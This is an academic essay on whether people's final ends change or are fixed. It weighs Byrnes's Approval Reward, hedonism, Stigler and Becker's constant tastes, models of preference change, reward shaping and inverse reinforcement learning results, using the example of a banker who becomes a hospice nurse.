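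Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people endorse some of their desires and not others. Suppose a woman likes reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will probably think of the walks as what she really wants and the reading as an addiction. Among bookish friends it would be the other way round. Byrnes thinks this happens because when people think about themselves, they usually have some idea of how they look to others. When she thinks of herself as a walker, she half imagines her friends' reaction, and the thought feels good. He concludes that what people around us admire has a disproportionate, though not exclusive, influence on which desires we endorse. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people accept changes in their goals.

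On this hypothesis, people's values can change a great deal when they come to admire different people, even though their reward function stays the same. Byrnes notes that thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Nadia may have stopped admiring successful bankers and started admiring the nurses who looked after her father. If so, the same reward that once made her proud of closing a deal would now make her proud of making a patient comfortable.

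Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from sociopaths, who he thinks get little or no Approval Reward. He cites the psychologist Martha Stout on how readily sociopaths appeal for pity. He thinks looking pitiable has no downside for them, though it presumably has one for everybody else. He also reports that when someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, which is a waste of time. He eventually decided that he was imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it.

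Byrnes also says that people are somewhat reluctant to do what a friend would disapprove of, even if they are sure the friend will never find out. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing that it cannot get out. The comparison is good, and the reluctance is familiar. But we would also expect that reluctance if people simply came to care about doing the right thing, so it does not favour his explanation over others.

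Much of the rest is conjecture, as Byrnes often says. He locates the mechanism in small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and says that as far as he knows nobody has found some of them. He thinks the missing ones may be among hundreds of such groups that nobody has studied.

One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that approval can explain why people punish rule-breakers only once punishing them is known to impress others, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed and suggested that people first punished those who directly made their lives worse, and that punishment later became a way to show one's values. Another reader wrote that she felt essentially no guilt but had always been extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. This looks like a counterexample, since Byrnes derives both feelings from the same reward. He suggested that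 she might feel guilt without noticing it, because she has trouble identifying her emotions. She thought this was partly right but doubted that she could miss so strong a feeling. He may be right about her, but if he can explain people who lack one of the feelings as easily as people who have both, neither kind of person is strong evidence for his theory.

A rival explanation of why people follow norms in private comes from Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, which describes a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms people use to learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. If people have such a system, someone might want to follow a rule even without imagining others' approval.

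### The cause of a desire and its object

Suppose Byrnes is right that Approval Reward led Nadia to care about her patients. The approval reading, on which she has only ever wanted approval, would not follow, because what causes a desire can differ from what the desire is for. If she wants her patients to be comfortable, her desire is satisfied when they are, whether or not anyone thinks better of her for it.

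Byrnes makes a similar distinction in an example about bringing good news to a friend called Zoe. Some theorists think that people always want prestige, and that he would want to make Zoe happy so that she would admire him more. Byrnes thinks he would find it good that Zoe was happy, and that her admiration would be incidental. He calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict more or less the same behaviour. But it is central to identifying his final ends, because on his theory he wants Zoe's happiness for its own sake, and on the prestige theory he wants it only as a means.

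The AI researcher Alex Turner argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward signal strengthens whatever processes in an agent led to the rewarded behaviour. If engineers reward a robot for picking up litter, they strengthen whatever made it go towards the litter. This could be a tendency to approach crisp packets and cans, and the robot might not know that it has a reward signal. In that case, it would not be picking up litter in order to get reward. Similarly, people who refuse heroin do not want it, though they may well believe that it would be more rewarding than anything else they could do that day.

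Turner's argument shows only that a trained agent need not seek reward. A robot that understood its training might come to want the reward itself, and some people do seem to live for applause. Someone's value function also changes when they learn which means work, so a change in it does not prove that they have new final ends. The girl, for example, may like the van's tune only as a sign of ice cream. So even if someone's reward function stays the same throughout their life, their final ends may change or stay the same.

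The best reply in defense of the view that ends are fixed is that a desire that fades when the reward stops was never independent of the reward. If Nadia's concern for her patients would fade after a few years among people who despised nurses, it seems strange to say that she had wanted their comfort for its own sake.

But a desire can depend on something without being a desire for it. Suppose a man loves a friend, but the friend treats him coldly for ten years and his love gradually dies. His love needed some warmth to survive, but it was not a desire for warmth. While he still loved his friend, he might have told his friend an unwelcome truth, knowing he would lose the friend's affection. He would not have done this if affection had been all he wanted.

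How quickly a desire fades is also evidence of whether its object is wanted only as a means. If Nadia wants to be a nurse only because it brings approval, she should lose interest as soon as she is convinced that it no longer will. If approval only trained her to care about nursing, her interest should fade gradually. Gradual fading is not conclusive, since habits also fade slowly, but it counts against the idea that she was nursing for approval all along.

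The reply is more convincing as a claim about prediction. If Nadia would come to care about whatever the people around her admired, then we could predict what she would be doing in thirty years much better from who her friends were likely to be than from her present concern for the dying. But that concern could still be a final end for as long as she had it.

If people can reward themselves by imagining approval, it is hard to tell whether a desire would survive without reward. Allport describes a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, although nobody praises him for careful work any more and it may even cost him money. Allport concludes that the motive has outlived the praise. Byrnes could say that the praise never stopped, because the workman still imagines someone he admires approving of his work. Taking away his real audience would not settle this. We would have to wait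 until he admired different people, who did not care about careful work, and see whether he still took the trouble.

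## Explaining every change by a fixed deeper end

The approval reading of Nadia's move to the hospice is one fixed-end explanation. People can explain almost any change this way by naming a deeper end that both the old value and the new one could serve. Suppose a man stops going to church and spends Sunday mornings with a running club instead. We might say he has always wanted company, and that he found it among the friendly runners after his friends at church moved away. On this account, he never wanted either church or running for its own sake.

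This explanation is plausible and must be true of some people, but it would be much less plausible without the detail about his friends. If he wanted company just as much at twenty as at forty, that desire alone cannot explain why he changed at forty. A fixed-end explanation also needs something that did change, such as his beliefs, circumstances or abilities, and it is only as good as the evidence for that change.

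### Pleasure as the only end

Psychological hedonism, which Mill held, is a form of psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately want only their own good. If hedonism is true, nobody acquires a new final end. Nadia, Kate the surgeon and Allport's reluctant mother would instead have found new sources of pleasure or relief.

People who find hedonism obvious often point out that we feel good when we get what we want. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln tells a fellow coach passenger that all good deeds are selfish. They then pass a sow whose piglets are stuck in the mud, and Lincoln stops the coach and pulls the piglets out. His companion asks where the selfishness was in that, and Lincoln answers that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there.

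Feinberg's reply goes back to Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who argued that we usually get pleasure from something because we already want or care about it. If Lincoln had not cared what happened to the animals, driving past them would not have disturbed his peace of mind. So his explanation seems to presuppose the concern he was trying to explain away.

Butler's point does not cover every pleasure, since people enjoy the sun on their faces without having wanted it beforehand. A hedonist can also accept that Lincoln wanted the piglets out of the mud and ask why he wanted that. Perhaps the squealing bothered him the way a car alarm bothers people who do not care about the car, and he rescued the piglets to get some quiet. Butler and Feinberg therefore do not refute hedonism, but they make it much less obvious by showing that we cannot infer that someone acted in order to feel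 better from the fact that he felt better afterwards.

The noise also doesn't explain what Lincoln said very well. He expected to be troubled all day, but by evening he would have been miles away from the sow. If he wanted only peace of mind, he should have been just as happy with a drink that made him forget the piglets. The psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments around escapes of this kind.

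### Constant tastes and growing skill

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) gave the fixed-end explanation a mathematical form in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much from one person to another. Their title, a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes, is usually taken to mean that an argument has to stop once two people find they like different things. Stigler and Becker instead compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

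In their theory, people do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They use these goods, along with their own time and skill, to produce the things they do want. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this with a person whose utility depends on how much music appreciation she gets, M, and on everything else she gets, Z:

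U = U(M, Z)

This function never changes. The amount of appreciation she gets depends on the time she spends on music, t, and on her "music capital", S, which is the training and experience that help her appreciate it:

M = M(t, S)

Her music capital depends in turn on how much music she has appreciated in the past and on her education, E:

S = h(past M, E)

An hour of listening therefore gives her some appreciation now and also makes her later hours more productive.

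Suppose an hour of string quartets gives a woman one unit of appreciation at twenty and three units at thirty. A unit that once took her sixty minutes now takes twenty. Stigler and Becker call this time a shadow price, and as it falls she wants more units, just as she would buy more strawberries if they became cheaper. At twenty she listened for two hours a week and got two units. If she now wants nine, she listens for three hours, and her friends say she has come to love quartets. If she wants only four, she listens for eighty minutes, less than before, although she gets twice as much out of music. So the model implies that her listening time will increase only if the amount she wants responds strongly to the shadow price. In the model, young people also have an extra reason to listen, since they have longer to benefit from what they learn.

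In this theory, by contrast, each dose of heroin uses up some of the user's capacity for euphoria, so later doses give him less. If he insists on nearly as much euphoria as before, he has to take more heroin, even though his taste for euphoria has not changed. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax on something harmfully addictive will mostly cost addicts money, whereas a tax on something beneficially addictive will mostly make people consume less of it.

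The model seems right about part of what happens to music lovers. Practised listeners can follow four instruments at once, and they get more from an hour of music than beginners do. But what the model implies about final ends depends on what "music appreciation" means. If it means pleasure that happens to come from music, the theory is a kind of hedonism that allows for training, and quartets are a means to pleasure. If it means appreciating music in particular, the woman already had this end at twenty, and presumably before she had heard any music. People with constant tastes would then also need an end for chess, one for surfing, and one for every future pastime. It seems more natural to say that some people come to care about chess. Stigler and Becker do not have to choose between the two meanings, because they want to predict how people spend their time and money.

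Another way to keep tastes fixed is to suppose that people gradually discover them. The economics paper *Preference Discovery* distinguishes learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. A man who first tries oysters at fifty might discover that he would have enjoyed them all his life. But he did not want them at thirty. His capacity to enjoy them stayed the same, but a person can develop new wants without a change in that capacity, just as the girl came to like the ice-cream van's tune without a change in her reward function.

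### Ends behind ends

A fixed-end explanation is sometimes plainly correct. In Ammann's example, which is much like Yudkowsky's drive to the supermarket, she values a yellow box only while she thinks it contains chocolates.

Ammann objects that we could explain every change this way. We can explain someone's interest in the box by a love of chocolates, that love by a love of tasty food, and the love of tasty food by a desire for pleasure. If the same person then took up fasting, we could say that they had found a subtler pleasure in self-control. Anyone willing to keep adding deeper ends can explain any change, and Ammann complains that such an account "explains too much (and thereby nothing at all)".

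Ammann also thinks these ends tell us less the deeper they are. If all we know about Garry, who taught himself to love poetry, is that he wants pleasure, we cannot predict whether he will get into jazz. We could predict better if we knew that he likes lines that break off unexpectedly. She adds that talking about values so abstractly can make them harder to acquire. Garry is more likely to persevere with poetry if his friend Harriet tells him what she finds marvellous in it than if she recommends it as an effective way to get pleasure. This is probably true, but Harriet could still be after pleasure even if she has reason to describe poetry in other terms.

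The objection works well against anyone who brings in a new deeper end whenever the last one fails, but less well against someone who names a single end in advance and sticks to it. The friend who says that Nadia only ever wanted approval may be wrong, but he has left his claim open to refutation. A hierarchy of ends may also be correct even though we could always extend it, as the yellow box shows.

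### Whether the change could have gone another way

Ammann uses her test, whether a change could have gone another way, mainly against the idea that children already have their adult values in latent form. She imagines a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child could become a pacifist who thinks people should resist every form of violence, or could come to believe that the state needs a monopoly on force to keep the peace. If both were really possible, the child did not already have either adult's values. Ammann adds that believing in latent values would not help us much, because we still would not know which values a particular child has.

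This argument is strong against latent values but weak against fixed-end explanations, because Nadia's choice of means could also have been different. The two adults in Ammann's example might both want as little violence as possible and disagree only about how to achieve it, perhaps because one grew up among Quakers and the other lived through a civil war.

The test can also miss real changes. Most children have no interest in romance until their teens. A seven-year-old who thinks kissing is disgusting does not want romance, and if she wants it later, her values have changed just as much whether or not her parents expected it. But if the change was bound to happen, Ammann would have to say that a latent value was unfolding.

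A more useful question is whether the two adults would still differ if they agreed about the facts. Suppose the pacifist became convinced that an armed police force would prevent far more violence than it caused. If she then gave up her pacifism, it had been a means of reducing violence. If she still refused to support armed police, she would have to care about something besides the amount of violence, such as not taking part in it. Her childhood feeling would then have developed into a final end that the other adult does not share. People seldom agree about the facts so completely, but unlike Ammann's question, this one distinguishes different ends from different beliefs.

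### Formal and substantive deeper ends

A formal deeper end has no content of its own, so it fits any behaviour. Examples are doing whatever one judges best, and getting satisfaction in a sense that covers anything a person might want. A substantive deeper end, such as comfort or other people's approval, has definite content, so some behaviour would be evidence that a person doesn't have it.

Feinberg shows how empty a formal end can be by questioning someone who claims that people desire only satisfaction. He asks what people want satisfied, and the answer is their desires. He then asks what they desire, and if the answer is satisfaction again, we still do not know what anybody wants.

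If Nadia's only final end is to do what she judges best, then that end has never changed. She would also have had it if she had stayed at the bank or become an arms dealer. This is compatible with saying that she came to want her patients cared for as an end in itself, because what she judges best may be what changed. The same question arises about Häggström's machine that makes paperclips until something worthier turns up, and the answer depends largely on whether "worthier" has any fixed content.

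A theorist can easily slide from a substantive end to a formal one without noticing. Suppose a hedonist is asked why a man ran into a burning house to save a stranger's child. The hedonist first appeals to pleasure as a feeling, and says that the man expected to enjoy being a hero. Told that the man was sure he would die, the hedonist says that he must have wanted to avoid the guilt of staying outside. But the man could have expected only a few minutes of guilt, because he was carrying a cyanide pill that he already planned to take that afternoon. If the hedonist now says that the man must have found it more pleasing to go in, or else he would not have gone, he is no longer talking about a feeling. He only means that the man chose to go in, which nobody denied, so his view can no longer be refuted even though he has found no new evidence for it.

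We can guard against this by asking in advance what people would have to do for the explanation to be wrong. Stigler and Becker's account of fashion does quite well by this standard. They suggest that people follow fashion to gain social distinction by spotting early what others will soon approve of. They admit that this sounds somewhat circular, because people seem to choose new things simply for being new. But their account leads to predictions that could have turned out false. Fashions should occur in things that other people see and that do not last long, so there should be more fashion in clothes than in engine pistons, and more in furniture than in houses. Stigler and Becker also expect people in rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same. If these predictions are right, they are evidence that people want distinction,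 but they do not show that people want it for its own sake or want nothing else from their clothes.

### Looking for causes

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove directly that tastes are constant, but they defend the assumption as useful. An economist who explains some behaviour by a change in tastes usually stops there and leaves further explanation to psychologists. One who assumes that tastes are constant has to keep looking for changes in prices and incomes, both defined broadly enough to include the value of people's time and skills.

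One of Stigler and Becker's examples concerns countries where life is changing fast. Young people usually adopt new ways more readily than old people, and many observers conclude that the young are more easily dazzled. Stigler and Becker point out that old people have spent decades acquiring skills and knowledge suited to the old way of life, and have only a few years left to benefit from learning new ones. The two groups might therefore behave differently even if they wanted the same things. If this explanation is right, old people whose skills are just as useful in the new conditions should adapt nearly as fast as the young, which researchers could test.

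Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), argue that people's fundamental preferences, meaning those that don't rest on any other preference, sometimes change. They still think researchers should consider explanations like Stigler and Becker's, because it is too easy to explain puzzling behaviour by supposing that someone's preferences have changed. This is sensible research advice, but it isn't evidence that ends are fixed, since looking for a fixed end behind every change can be useful even if some ends do change.

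People who think that ends change can still look for causes. Allport thought that the reluctant mother's love for her son grew out of years of looking after him, and other psychologists can investigate whether looking after a child has that effect. Keeping tastes fixed can also require strained assumptions. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley, who suspects that the changes in belief we would have to assume may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

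A change prompted by new information is not always a change of means. In one of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, an outgoing person who has always enjoyed social events gets a letter saying that someone they love has died, and stops wanting to go to any. The letter caused the change, but the person did not learn from it that parties would fail to bring about something else they wanted. A defender of fixed ends therefore has to show that the news bore on whether the old value still served the deeper end, not just that it came before the change.

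Strohmaier and Messerli also argue from biology. Heroin interferes with the brain, and if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising for heavy use to leave all the fundamental ones unchanged. Heroin does not seem the best example, because growing tolerance is also a change in the brain, and Stigler and Becker's model already allows for that. Strohmaier and Messerli's other examples, growing up and pregnancy, are more convincing. If a teenager becomes interested in romance by getting better at producing something they already wanted at seven, it is hard to say what that something is.

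### Models in which preferences change

Economists might prefer constant tastes simply because they have good mathematical models of them. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares a model of that kind with two others. Some invented numbers for Nadia can show how they differ. Suppose that nursing is worth 8 to her if people approve of it and nothing if they do not, and that banking is worth 5. At first she thinks approval is as likely as not, so nursing is worth

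½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4

and she stays at the bank. She then hears how people talk about hospice nurses and raises the probability of approval to three quarters. Nursing is now worth 6, and she leaves. Only her information has changed, which is how Bradley's simplest model, classical conditioning, explains every change in preference. His second model also lets her prior beliefs change, meaning roughly the assumptions she uses to interpret what she hears, but it still keeps her fundamental desires fixed.

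In his third model, generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can change as well. She might go on thinking that approval is as likely as not, but come to care about her patients, so that nursing is worth 4 to her even if nobody approves. Nursing is then worth

½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6

and again she leaves. This model does not exclude fixed-end explanations. It treats them as the special case in which desires happen to stay the same, so Stigler and Becker cannot claim that theirs is the more general approach. Of course, a model that allows more kinds of change can also fit more behaviour, and that makes it easier to misuse.

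*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) treats preference change as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, rather than as a mechanical result of a person's intrinsic desires and her information. This fits people who have to decide what a useful life would be better than it fits the person who got the letter, since grief is not a decision. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, finds Bradley's model unrealistic and thinks it neglects an important way in which preferences change. He describes it as a model of how people revise their preferences to stay consistent once some of them have changed. If so, it could explain how Nadia's concern for her patients would affect her view of night shifts and low pay, but not how she came to have that concern.

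Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which motivate a given person at a given time. Someone who knows little about wine may choose by colour, sweetness and price, and not care when he reads on a label that a wine is oaky. If oakiness starts to matter to him, his preferences can change although he has learned nothing new about any wine.

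Dietrich and List's model rests on two assumptions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that are the same on every dimension that motivates him. The second, in its simple version, is that when a dimension starts or stops motivating him, his preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension. Dietrich and List prove that, given these assumptions and some technical conditions, the value of an option is the sum of its values on the dimensions that motivate him. Suppose a large car scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 5 and 9. A driver who cares only about convenience prefers the large car, by 8 to 5. If he starts to care about efficiency too, he prefers the small one, by 14 to 10.

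Dietrich and List discuss why many drivers had turned against SUVs. They argue that people always knew SUVs used a lot of petrol, so this was not what changed their minds. But petrol had also become more expensive, and they only presume that allowing for the price increase would still show a change in preferences. Stigler and Becker might add that driving a small car had become a way to gain distinction.

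Cases in which people stop caring about something are harder to explain by a change in what they know. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, a poor person gradually becomes rich and no longer cares how anything affects the poor, though he remembers everything he used to know about poverty. He may have cared about the poor only because he was one of them. To test this, a defender of fixed ends would have to find out whether he had ever helped poor people in a way that did not benefit him.

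In this model too, something stays fixed when efficiency starts to matter to the driver. He already had the same scores for efficiency, but they had no effect. These scores are much more like Ammann's latent values than like deeper ends, though a defender of fixed ends could try to claim them as such. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a capitalist businessman survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Even if he already had a hidden score for helping others, he was not making money in order to help anyone. A fixed-end explanation requires an end, such as admiration or a sense of importance, that his business already served and that charity serves better now that he has nearly died.

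## Why the same choices fit both explanations

Even if someone names a definite deeper end and points to a real change in circumstances, a person's choices may fit a new final end just as well. This is true even of ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether a woman prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A neighbour who sees her carrying the wood home learns only that it suits some purpose of hers.

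### Three explanations with the same numbers

Suppose banking is worth 6 to Nadia because of the comfort it pays for. On the approval reading, approval is worth 10 to her, and she now thinks nursing has a 0.8 chance of winning it. Nursing is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and she leaves the bank. On the new-end reading, she values the care of her patients at 8 for its own sake, and she also leaves the bank. Both readings can also explain why she stayed at the bank before. She may have put the chance of approval at only 0.5, or she may have valued the care of patients at only 5. Either way, nursing was then worth 5 to her, less than banking.

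The readings differ when approval is impossible. If nobody could ever think better of her for nursing, nursing would be worth 0 on the approval reading but still 8 on the new-end reading.

A third possibility is that she wants to believe she has helped people, and that this belief is worth 8 to her. Taking away other people's approval would not take away the belief, so she would go on nursing, just as she would if she cared about the patients. To tell these two motives apart, we can imagine a pill that would convince her for the rest of her life that she had helped the dying. She has to decide whether to take it while she still knows that the belief would be false. If she wants only the belief, she should stay at the bank and take the pill, which gives her 6 + 8 = 14, but if she wants the patients cared for, the pill is worth nothing to her.

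| What Nadia could do | She wants approval | She wants patients cared for | She wants to believe she has helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nursing, approval likely | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nursing, no approval possible | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Banking with the pill | 6 | 6 | 14 |

Mixed motives make this harder. Suppose that she values caring for patients at 4 in itself and approval at 5, so that nursing is worth 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. Without approval, nursing is worth only 4, and she goes back to the bank, as she would if she had wanted only approval. Her return would therefore not show that she never cared about the patients for their own sake. To find out, we would have to offer her a worse job at the bank, worth perhaps 3. She would turn it down if she had mixed motives and take it if she wanted only approval.

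### Trading beliefs against desires

In these sums, only the product of probability and utility affects what Nadia does. A 0.8 chance of something worth 10 comes to 8, and so does a 0.5 chance of something worth 16. So we could also say that her belief about nursing never changed and that she came to want approval more.

In standard decision theory, people revise their probabilities when they get new evidence and leave their utilities alone. Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, points out that the formal theory also allows the opposite, and he argues that nothing else justifies the custom either. Müller and Cannon quote him when they complain that decision theorists have paid very little attention to the revision of goals. He seems to show that fixed desires are a convention of the theory rather than a result of it. But this doesn't help people who think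 that ends change, because a theorist can also rewrite any change of desire as a change of belief.

Probabilities and values are harder to exchange for each other when we look at more than one decision. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes someone with a startup idea who would feel better believing in a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion than in a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion. Both are worth $0.9 billion on average. Suppose he then gets news that is twice as likely if the startup is going to succeed. His 10 per cent should rise to about 18 per cent, which makes the startup worth $1.64 billion. If he starts from 90 per cent, he reaches only 95 per cent. To value the startup at $1.64 billion with a prize of $1 billion, he would have to believe his chance of success was 164 per cent, which is impossible.

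The same is true of Nadia. Suppose she hears something that is twice as likely if people will look down on her nursing as if they won't. If she began with a probability of 0.8 that her friends would approve and a utility of 10, the probability falls to 0.67, nursing is worth 6.7, and she stays. If she began with 0.5 and 16, the probability falls to 0.33, nursing is worth 5.3, and she returns to the bank. Bets would also distinguish the two. At 0.8 she should pay up to 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if her friends approve, and at 0.5 only up to 50p.

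A theorist could still keep the probability at 0.5 by saying that the news changed her desires instead. To explain the 80p, he would also have to say that £1 is worth more to her if her friends approve of her than if they don't. This is consistent but strange, and he would have to say the same about everything else she might bet on her friends' opinion. That is a good reason to explain her response to news by her beliefs, although it isn't a mathematical one. It also doesn't show whether approval is what she wants.

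We can also change our description of what she wants. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that any behaviour fits the theory of expected utility, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. Nadia's only final end might have been to work at a bank for some years and then at a hospice. Nobody would believe this, but nothing she has done contradicts it. Some philosophers want to restrict such descriptions so that the theory does not become trivial. Schwarz doesn't mind if the theory makes no predictions on its own. If he is right, we need other assumptions to learn anything about Nadia's ends from her choices.

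### Moving a reward from an end to its means

Reinforcement learning has a precise version of the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how far engineers can change an agent's reward function without changing which behaviour is best. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ (gamma) for each step of delay. Give every situation any number you like, and call it the potential of that situation, Φ (phi). Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same if we add the following to the reward for each step:

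γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Suppose that a woman works to get money and spends the money on comfort. Her only reward is 10, when she becomes comfortable, and γ is 0.9. Now let the potential of having money be 10 and every other potential be 0. Her rewards become:

working, which leads to money: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

spending, which leads to comfort: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

Her reward now comes from getting money, and she gets none for comfort. When she decides whether to work, the whole plan is still worth 9 to her, because the original reward of 10 came one step later and was discounted to 9, while the new reward of 9 comes at once.

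This works for any potentials, because she gains a situation's discounted potential when she enters it and loses its potential when she leaves. Over a whole course of action these amounts cancel, except for the potential of the starting situation, which is the same whatever she does. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the theorem's proof and the corollary that each situation's value falls by its potential.

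We can tell a love of money from a love of comfort by considering what someone would do if the money could never be spent. When the woman with the new rewards holds on to her money for another step, her reward under the formula is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If she could never spend it, she would lose 1 at every step for ever, a total of 9 when discounted back to the day she starts work. That cancels the 9 she got for the money, so she would have no reason to work. Mill's miser, by contrast, enjoys having money and would keep earning it even if every shop closed. Someone who acquired a real love of money like his would lose nothing by keeping it. The two sets of rewards in the theorem therefore seem to be two ways of recording the same interest in comfort.

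Klassen also notes that if each potential equals the most reward the agent could expect from that situation onwards, the agent gets zero for the right move and a negative reward for a wrong one. In the example, the potentials are 9 for being at work and 10 for having money. Working then brings her 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, spending brings her 10 − 10 = 0, and keeping the money still brings her −1. A hedonist could say that she only wants to avoid these pangs, much as Lincoln's peace of mind is supposed to explain why he rescued the piglets. But we can work out the size of each pang only from how much comfort she would lose by making the mistake.

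Some added rewards change which behaviour is best. Klassen describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Similarly, a man who loves losing weight and does not mind putting it back on could diet every spring and regain the weight each time, for the rest of his life. In both cases, the repeated cycle shows that progress has become rewarding in itself. Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the reward, other than theirs or a rescaling, can alter the best policy in some environment.

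### Changing the circumstances

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and they can do this better by watching the agent in several environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may want only to reach x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever that does not make its route longer. Both explanations fit as long as the walls stay where they are. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent might go to y once x is at least eleven steps away and y no more than four, which would show that it values y and roughly how much.

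Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could choose which situations an agent's actions lead to would need few experiments to work out its rewards. She would first make the agent choose between pairs of situations until she found the best and the worst. For every other situation, she would then offer a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. With a hundred situations and an accuracy of one per cent, this takes around twenty experiments, because she can test many situations at once. She still could not tell whether the agent counts its rewards in pounds or pence, but the unit doesn't affect its choices.

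With a single environment, the problem is much worse. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. Such agents reveal more than perfect ones, because how often they choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it. Suppose we know these frequencies exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that we can still assign any value v we like to each situation, and that exactly one reward function will then produce both these values and the observed behaviour:

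reward = λ × log(probability of the action) + v(present situation) − γ × expected v(next situation)

Here λ (lambda) measures how random the agent's choices are. The last two terms are a reward of the kind Ng and colleagues add, with −v as the potential. Counting gives the same result. Three situations with two possible actions in each require six rewards, but the behaviour gives only three independent numbers, since the probabilities of the two actions in each situation add up to one. That leaves three numbers free, one for each situation.

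According to Cao and colleagues, the fundamental difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones, which closely resembles the difficulty of separating ends from means. They also point out that many methods of inferring rewards tacitly assume that the agent acts only for immediate rewards. Someone who applied such a method to a commuter would conclude that he enjoys riding the train, even if he rides it only to get to work.

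A change in patience can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the working woman can also rest now, which is worth 6 to her. Work is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if she wants comfort, and also 9 if she has come to want money for itself, so she works in either case. Now suppose that her discount factor γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If she wants comfort, work is worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she rests. If she wants the money, work is still worth 9, so she keeps working. Cao and colleagues show that we can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

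For people, we would usually have to estimate the discount factors too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a test in a toy environment with two agents that share a reward function but discount differently. The researchers could find a reward function that fitted both agents' behaviour whatever pair of discount factors they assumed. About 40 per cent of these functions led to large errors in new tasks. So a reward function that fits all the behaviour observed so far may still predict badly once circumstances change.

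All of these results assume that rewards stay the same while circumstances change. That is reasonable for a robot in two mazes on the same afternoon, but whether Nadia's rewards stayed the same is what is in dispute. Suppose that people admire hospice nurses for five years and then stop, and she goes back to the bank. She may have wanted approval all along, or she may have cared about her patients and then stopped caring. Comparing her with a colleague who works where nobody admires nurses would not settle it either, unless we already knew that they wanted the same things. How quickly she went back would still be some evidence, as it is with any desire that fades.

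### When the agent makes mistakes

People also make mistakes in pursuing what they want. A man who has repeatedly tried to give up smoking may want to stop, but an observer who assumes that people reliably choose what they most want will conclude that he prefers to smoke. To allow for mistakes, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function and a "planner", which contains the person's skills and biases and turns the rewards into behaviour. The paper proves that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. This is trivially true because the planner could ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour regardless.

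Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Any such program contains enough information to work out the person's behaviour, so with a few more lines it could produce an absurd explanation of that behaviour instead. In one such explanation, she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. In another, whatever she does is rewarding at that moment, and she never looks ahead. These explanations are always among the simplest, at least in any reasonable programming language.

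We also cannot use simplicity to tell a person's reward function from its exact opposite. Suppose that Nadia wants her patients to be comfortable and is good at getting what she wants. We could instead say that she wants them to suffer and always does what will most frustrate her own wishes. She would behave in the same way, and the second description needs only two extra minus signs. More experiments would not help, because her behavior in each would fit both descriptions.

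Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are much more complicated than absurd ones, because they have to include details of human bias. For example, a sensible account of what people want would have to include one study's finding that people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and that the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They say this argument is a conjecture, but the point about opposites does not depend on it.

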